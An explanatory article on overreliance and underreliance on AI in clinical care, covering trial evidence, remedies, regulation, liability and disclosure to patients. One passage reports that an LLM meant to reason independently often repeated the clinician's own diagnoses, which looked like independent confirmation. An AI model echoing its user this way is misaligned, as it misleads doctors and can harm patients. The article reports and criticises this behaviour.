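Doctors don't have time to examine the reasoning behind every recommendation. Certainty ratings are meant to help them choose which ones to check, but may make people more cautious about all of them. In the experiment with law school questions, showing people the AI's probabilities raised their rate of recovery from its wrong answers from 27.5% to 35.0%, but lowered their rate of agreement with its right answers from 62.5% to 55.0%. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

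Qazi and colleagues tested a stronger warning in the trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosis diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The group that saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

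According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour was based on how three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so only two of the raters were independent of it. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

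Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If two models rate a recommendation at 95% and the third detects that the dose is wrong for a child and rates it at 50%, the average is 80% and the light turns red. If all three miss the error and rate the recommendation at 95%, the light is orange. If they all miss it and rate the recommendation at 100%, the light is green, and the doctor will probably check the dangerous prescription less than she would with no light.

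How often all three models miss the same error depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If each missed one error in five, independently of the others, all three would miss the same error one time in 125. If they always missed the same errors, it would be one time in five. LLMs from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the true rate is probably somewhere in between.

The warning may work less well on a ward than it did in the trial. The raters were judging errors that researchers had inserted, and GPT-5.1 could have detected these because they differed from its own usual output. It is less likely to detect its own mistakes. Half of the recommendations were also wrong, a far higher share than a doctor would normally see.

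The published result is a single score that combines right and wrong advice. Physicians could earn up to 18 points for the final diagnosis and smaller amounts for other plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next steps, according to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations. The higher average therefore doesn't show whether physicians resisted more of the planted errors, or whether the orange lights led them to reject some good advice. It also doesn't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure at the top of the screen. Still, this is one of the few remedies that a randomised trial with physicians has found to help when much of the advice is wrong.

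### Answering first, or waiting

Designers can also make software that requires people to think before they can accept its advice, which Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call cognitive forcing. Users may have to enter their own decision first, wait for the advice, or request it. In their experiment on the nutritional content of meals, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and participants who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. A hospital that introduced forced pauses could expect complaints, and doctors in a hurry might wait out the delay and then accept the advice without thinking about it.

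Evidence from clinicians suggests that answering first also has drawbacks. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports on 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. These radiologists also found it less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They may have felt committed to what they had written, like the German dermatologists who had also answered first.

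LLMs complicate the matter because the doctor's answer can also influence the software. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues worked with 70 clinicians and compared having the AI give its opinion first with having the clinician do so. The AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed. *From Tool to Teammate*, another account of the trial, reports a gain over conventional resources of 9.9 points when the AI went first and 6.8 points when the clinician did. The difference was not statistically significant.

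The AI was supposed to reason independently when it answered second, but it often repeated what the clinician had written. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor who takes this agreement for independent confirmation will become more confident even when she is wrong.

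*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same problem in eight models and found that a clinician's reasoning could make the models' answers better or worse. One solution is for the doctor and the software to answer separately and see each other's opinions only after both have finished. This prevents the doctor's reasoning from influencing the software's answer, but it doesn't help when a doctor won't change her mind.

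### Passing uncertain cases to a person

All these remedies assume that a doctor sees every recommendation. Under selective use, the software decides only the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person, ideally without showing its guess, so that its least certain advice can't sway anyone.

The software needs a rule for choosing which cases to pass on. A simple one compares the expected harm of letting the software decide with the expected harm and cost of asking a doctor:

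pass the case on if 1 − p > h + r / C

Here p is the software's probability of being right on this case, h is the doctor's error rate on similar cases, r is the cost of the doctor's time, and C is the harm from an error, measured in the same units as r. Suppose doctors get 8% of such cases wrong and the harm from one error equals the cost of 50 readings, so that r / C is 2%. The software should then pass any case to the doctor if its own chance of being wrong is above 10%.

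In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, the software gives 700 a high certainty rating and gets seven of them wrong. It gives the other 300 a low rating and would get 60 of them wrong. A doctor reading all 1,000 would make 28 mistakes on the first group and 30 on the second.

| Who decides | Errors in 1,000 scans | Scans the doctor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 67 | 0 |
| Doctor alone | 58 | 1,000 |
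| Software when sure, doctor otherwise | 37 | 300 |

These invented figures show how the combination can beat both the doctor and the software without the doctor having to judge any advice. This depends on the doctor being better than the software at the difficult cases in particular. A doctor who is excellent on average but gets 25% of the difficult scans wrong would make 75 mistakes on them, so passing those scans to the doctor would do harm.

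The software's certainty must also be accurate for the hospital's own patients. If a new scanner produces images that the software misreads with high certainty, those scans never reach a doctor. With ordinary decision support, a doctor would have had the chance to notice the mistake. A missed cancer also usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall, so a sensible rule would use a different value of C for each kind of mistake and send more of the scans that the software would classify as normal to a doctor.

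### Training

The usual proposal is to teach doctors about AI's limits. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had taken a 20-hour course, according to NEJM Clinician, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The second trial required at least ten hours of training, so neither trial included untrained physicians for comparison. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to a course or a waiting list, then give both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice.

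The content of training probably matters more than its length. A lecture on how LLMs invent facts may make doctors more suspicious in general, leading some to reject good advice. Practising on a particular tool and seeing the right answer after each case could teach them where it fails, for example that it confuses old scars with tumours. Medical schools have started to combine the two. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then worked with a chatbot in a specially built exercise. But developers update their products often, so a doctor who has learned one version's weaknesses may look for the wrong mistakes in the next.

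### Effects and costs

Whether a remedy for poor reliance stays in use on a busy ward can depend on how much time it takes. Even useful AI advice can slow doctors down. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer to make them.

| Remedy | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Cost in time |
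|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted areas of an image | No clear reduction, even when the highlights were obviously wrong | Little evidence of a change | A brief look |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About the same as with a plain diagnosis | Probably lower | About three times as much text to read (189 words on average, against 63) |
| Citations | Higher when they seemed to support a wrong answer | Lower when they seemed to support a right one | Reading the cited passages |
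| Visible steps and tools | No clear difference | Unknown, because physicians only ranked answers | Reading a sometimes long and circular record |
| Interactive copilot | Unknown | Unknown | 118 seconds per case, against 113 without it |
| Traffic-light rating with an accuracy figure | Probably lower, since scores rose by 7.6 points | Unknown | A glance, plus extra checking after a warning |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Lower | Higher | A complete first reading of every case |
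| Passing on uncertain cases | None for cases read without advice, but confident errors go unseen | None for cases read without advice | Saves the time spent on cases the software decides |
| Training | Trained physicians still made errors | Unknown | 10 to 20 hours in the two trials, plus updates |

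## What can hospitals, courts and regulators do to earn trust?

Clinicians and patients cannot keep up with every software update, so they depend on institutions to test programs before use, monitor them afterwards and take responsibility for the harm they cause. This supports what Luhmann called system trust. But people can keep trusting a system long after the performance that earned their trust has declined, so safeguards have to catch mistakes as well as reassure people.

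### A trial of the whole arrangement

An accuracy study runs software on old scans with known outcomes and counts its mistakes. This is a sensible first test, but it can't show how radiologists will act when they use the software. For example, a radiologist reading alone might check a scan less carefully if the software has rated it low risk.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested software and radiologists together. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and it helped them look for cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson,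 2026) compared interval cancers in the two groups. These are cancers found between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after a clear scan.

The medical reference service epocrates gives the specificity in both groups, and Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. Together with the published rates of interval cancer, these figures imply roughly the following results:

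| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Two radiologists without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 340 | about 260 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | about 80% | about 74% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The press text carried by ecancer overstates the evidence by saying that AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. There were 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 18%. Gommers and colleagues designed the MASAI trial to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the old method by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the screening met that standard. The claim that women in the AI group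 had fewer aggressive or advanced interval cancers rests on even smaller numbers.

The table shows that screening with AI found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Radiologists would have found some of the others at a later round, perhaps when they were harder to treat. Some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. The trial can't yet show how many cancers were of each kind, but later screening rounds should help.

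Even so, this is much stronger evidence than accuracy on stored scans. Both groups went through the same programme in the same period, so the way of reading is the most likely reason for any difference, and the researchers counted cancers in patients rather than agreement with an expert. The result applies to the arrangement they tested, in which two radiologists still read the scans that the software rated as high-risk, although the summary by epocrates calls it "AI-enabled single reading". A hospital that dropped the second reader for all scans could not cite MASAI as support.

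### When a tool does less than expected

Good results in trials don't guarantee good results elsewhere. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, including adenomas, which can become cancer. Randomised trials had suggested that doctors find more adenomas when software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such system, GI Genius, in everyday use at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers expected the software to raise the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm from 30% to 35%, and the gain to last after doctors stopped using it.

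| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but the researchers detected no gain among the experienced ones. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the change for the experienced group between a fall of five percentage points and a rise of two, so the expected five-point gain is unlikely. However, the measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss any improvement in finding those. Pedersen and colleagues also excluded national screening programme patients who had a positive stool test, and the software might do better in that group.

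A clinic could easily miss such a disappointment. It would need about 1,400 colonoscopies without the software and another 1,400 with it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. Most of the Norwegian doctors did between 70 and 330 in each phase, so hospitals that use the same product have good reason to pool their results.

Before a program goes live, a hospital can run it silently, hiding its output from staff, and compare that output with what happened to the patients. This would expose a program that misreads images from the local scanner. The hospital should also compare the program's results across groups of patients. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a common risk prediction tool that gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. Its developers had used the cost of past care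 as a measure of medical need, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Even if the tool had predicted costs perfectly, it could still have directed help away from sicker patients.

A silent test might not have predicted the Norwegian result, though, because accurate marks don't help a doctor who has already seen the polyps. A hospital also has to measure how doctors use the software.

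Hospitals mostly lack the means to monitor AI systems. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report*, which Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published in June 2026, records that British healthcare professionals described large gaps in monitoring, including trouble recording near misses and following a system's performance over time. In a separate discussion, technology companies said that the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in Britain report problems with medicines and devices, suits AI poorly, and that reports from clinicians would not be enough. One reason is that a doctor who accepts a wrong answer usually doesn't know there is anything to report. The companies suggested building record-keeping into the software, including records of how clinicians rely on it.

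The National Commission into the Regulation of AI made its recommendations in September. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main proposal to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation only after performing safely in real use. Monitoring would continue while the product was in use, and its safety record, including adverse incidents, would be public. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that manufacturers who break the rules could face fines. It also reports that many manufacturers now place their own AI products in the lowest risk class, which leaves regulators knowing little about them. The government had not yet responded when the Commission published these proposals.

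Sagona and colleagues think patients need a record of safe results more than an explanation of how the software works. Publishing the software's safety record could meet that need.

### What the public and the law expect of human oversight

The MHRA's June report also describes what people in Britain want, and nearly every part of that description mentions human oversight. The Health Foundation, a charity that acted as the Commission's research partner, analysed a December 2025 survey of 2,214 UK adults. Respondents were most comfortable with AI for administrative tasks and least comfortable with it for deciding which patients to see first. They found every use less acceptable without a human overseer, and acceptance fell most for high-risk clinical uses. Women, people aged 16 to 24 and those with low or insecure incomes tended to be more wary in a larger survey of 8,000 people.

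Many people in the December survey wanted AI to be at least as safe as the best healthcare professionals, and a minority thought it would never be safe enough. Gommers and colleagues compared AI-supported screening with ordinary practice, not with the best radiologists in Sweden. A program that matched an average specialist would not meet the demanding standard many respondents set, although it might greatly improve care in a town with no specialist.

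The Commission's open call for evidence drew 761 responses. Among patients and the public, 77% called the present rules too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. People with strong opinions are the most likely to answer such a call, so the size of this gap may not reflect wider opinion.

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, which include medical devices with AI that need an independent assessment before sale. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

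- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements did not yet bind hospitals and device makers at the end of 2026. They were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028.

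Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since the errors that Qazi and colleagues planted in AI advice misled trained physicians. A hospital could satisfy the wording by training its staff and installing an override button, but it would need to measure how often staff accept wrong advice to know whether the oversight works.

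In American law, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can check its advice. Under a 2016 statute, decision support is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's records, and it must give recommendations to a healthcare professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that reads images is therefore a device even if a radiologist can easily check its marks, while an LLM that cites its sources might be exempt.

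The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a range of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes the incentive to add inappropriate options to a good recommendation, but it also relies more on the doctor's review. Doctors can read the basis for a recommendation and still misjudge it, and the sources that CORA cited sometimes misled the physicians who read them.

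### Can supervisors keep their skills?

European and American rules both assume that the clinician could do the job without the software. Budzyń and colleagues tested this in a study published in 2025, at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI. They compared examinations performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is about 60 fewer patients with an adenoma found for every 1,000 examined without AI.

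The doctors may have grown used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign anyone to use AI or to avoid it. Sánchez notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that the season or a longer trend may have affected the results. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered.

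Pedersen and colleagues' last phase provides a second test, because the Norwegian doctors went back to working without AI. The experienced doctors' rate was 27.2%, close to the 28.3% they had started with, and the less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either. However, the study was too small to refute the Polish result. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a true rate as low as about 23% after AI, a fall of five percentage points. The Norwegian team also counted polyps of at least 5 mm, while the Polish team counted adenomas.

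AI might help doctors who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced that result.

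The evidence is too thin for a hospital to conclude whether AI causes doctors to lose skill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that people expect a human to check the AI's decisions, but the check is less useful if the human puts in less effort because the AI is there. Any loss of skill could also stay hidden until the system fails, since the doctor and the software together may still find more disease than the doctor once did alone. A hospital could look for it by scheduling some sessions without AI and tracking each doctor's results, although the patients in those sessions would go without whatever help the software gives.

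### What jurors punish

A skilled supervisor must also feel free to disagree with the software. Legal scholars long feared that malpractice law would make doctors too reluctant to follow AI. The law tends to protect doctors who provide standard care, so a doctor who harms a patient by following an unusual recommendation might look reckless.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in March 2020 with a sample of American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have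 made the same decision. A lower rating implies a greater risk of liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts leave the decision to lay jurors.

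| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

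In all four groups, participants gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. A doctor who received unusual advice was about as safe accepting it as rejecting it. These results give little support to the old fear that accepting unusual advice is riskier, although doctors who believe this may still avoid doing so. Americans also seem to have become more lenient toward doctors who reject standard advice. The penalty for doing so was 1.9 points in 2020 and 0.7 in 2023, although the two samples came from different survey companies.

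The problem is worse for radiologists, because an AI mark on a scan becomes evidence that the disease was visible. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In a case about missed brain bleeding, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, compared with half when AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when AI had found it.

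This gives radiologists a reason to act on everything the software flags. Suppose it flags 100 brain scans and ten of them show bleeding. A radiologist who orders more tests for all 100 will never have to explain in court why she ignored the software, but 90 patients will have tests they didn't need. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, which leads to anxiety and follow-up tests for patients.

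When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half of the participants acting as jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third among those told how often the AI wrongly called a scan clear. Hospitals that measure a program's errors can therefore use the figures to defend doctors as well as to protect patients.

In the Penn State experiment, a second reading of the scan also reduced blame. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the warning. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so participants were responding to the procedure rather than the result. But a hospital that adopts two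 readings for legal protection may also make its doctors less willing to accept good advice.

All participants in these experiments read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides. The experiments are still relevant to settlements because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

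### Who should answer for harm?

In all these cases the doctor was the one on trial. The companies that met the British Commission worried that clinicians could become "liability sinks", taking the blame for failures in products that other people designed. At another meeting, lawyers, regulators and medical defence organisations also said that clinicians, and through them the National Health Service, can end up bearing most of the financial risk when an AI product goes wrong, partly because sellers describe their products as decision support.

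In MHRA's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026), some respondents would hold the clinician liable, some the hospital and some the manufacturer. Several proposed that each party should be liable for what it controls, which seems the fairest principle. The manufacturer controls what an update changes, the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and the radiologist controls only how she uses the time and information she has. If the hospital allows her 30 seconds per scan, holding her alone liable for a missed tumour gives it no reason to allow more time.

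According to HTN, the Commission's final recommendations include contracts between manufacturers and hospitals that specify which risks each side will control, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden. The Commission also wants the health department to bring organisations together to make sure patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard, but it leaves open how they would do so.

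A right to redress helps only people who can use it. Sagona and colleagues describe a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, brought by the families of two patients who died after the company denied them coverage. The families allege that the company used an AI tool with a 90% error rate, knowing that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. Even as allegations, these claims illustrate how an appeals process can leave almost all errors uncorrected when few people use it. A patient harmed by a misread scan is in an even weaker position, because an insurer must at least send a letter refusing to pay, while this patient may never learn that software was involved.

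### Should doctors disclose every use of AI?

The usual argument for disclosure is that patients can't choose treatment freely if the doctor withholds something that would affect their choice. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 1999 case in which a patient's eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a fatty lump from it. The surgery had been appropriate, but the hospital had not clearly warned that it could tear the muscle that lifts the eyelid. The court held that the hospital had wronged the patient by taking away the chance to decide. By the same reasoning, a hospital that concealed an AI system's part in a risky decision might be at fault even if the system had worked well.

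British respondents strongly preferred to be told when AI is used, especially in high-risk care. The Commission also arranged workshops with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities, who asked for plain language, the chance to speak to a person and the option to refuse.

However, telling patients about every use of AI could make them miss the one disclosure that matters. Software may schedule the appointment, sharpen the X-ray, check the prescription for interactions and draft the letter home, and a patient who has to acknowledge all four will probably stop reading. Zhang warns that doctors who fear lawsuits will disclose too much, which will make patients more anxious and reduce consent to a formality. Disclosure can also reduce a patient's trust in the doctor, as Reis and colleagues' study of advertisements suggests. But that is a poor reason for secrecy, because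 patients who find out later have better grounds for distrust.

Zhang proposes four levels of duty to inform patients, depending on how much the software decides by itself and how much it affects the relationship between doctor and patient. The British Commission also favours a proportionate approach. An Australian legal test that Zhang discusses could help decide individual cases, based on whether an ordinary patient, or this particular patient, would consider the information important. Most people would want to know that no radiologist had looked at their X-ray, but would not care that software had sharpened it. A patient who has said that she distrusts AI should be told about smaller uses too.

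A general notice can cover routine uses of AI. The doctor should tell the patient in person when software makes a decision alone, when she has followed the software over her own opinion, or when the patient could choose a different kind of care. The hospital can also record every use in the patient's notes, including the software version and what it recommended. This takes none of the patient's attention at the time. If a tumour is found two years later, the patient and her lawyer can check whether the software missed it or the doctor overruled the software's warning.
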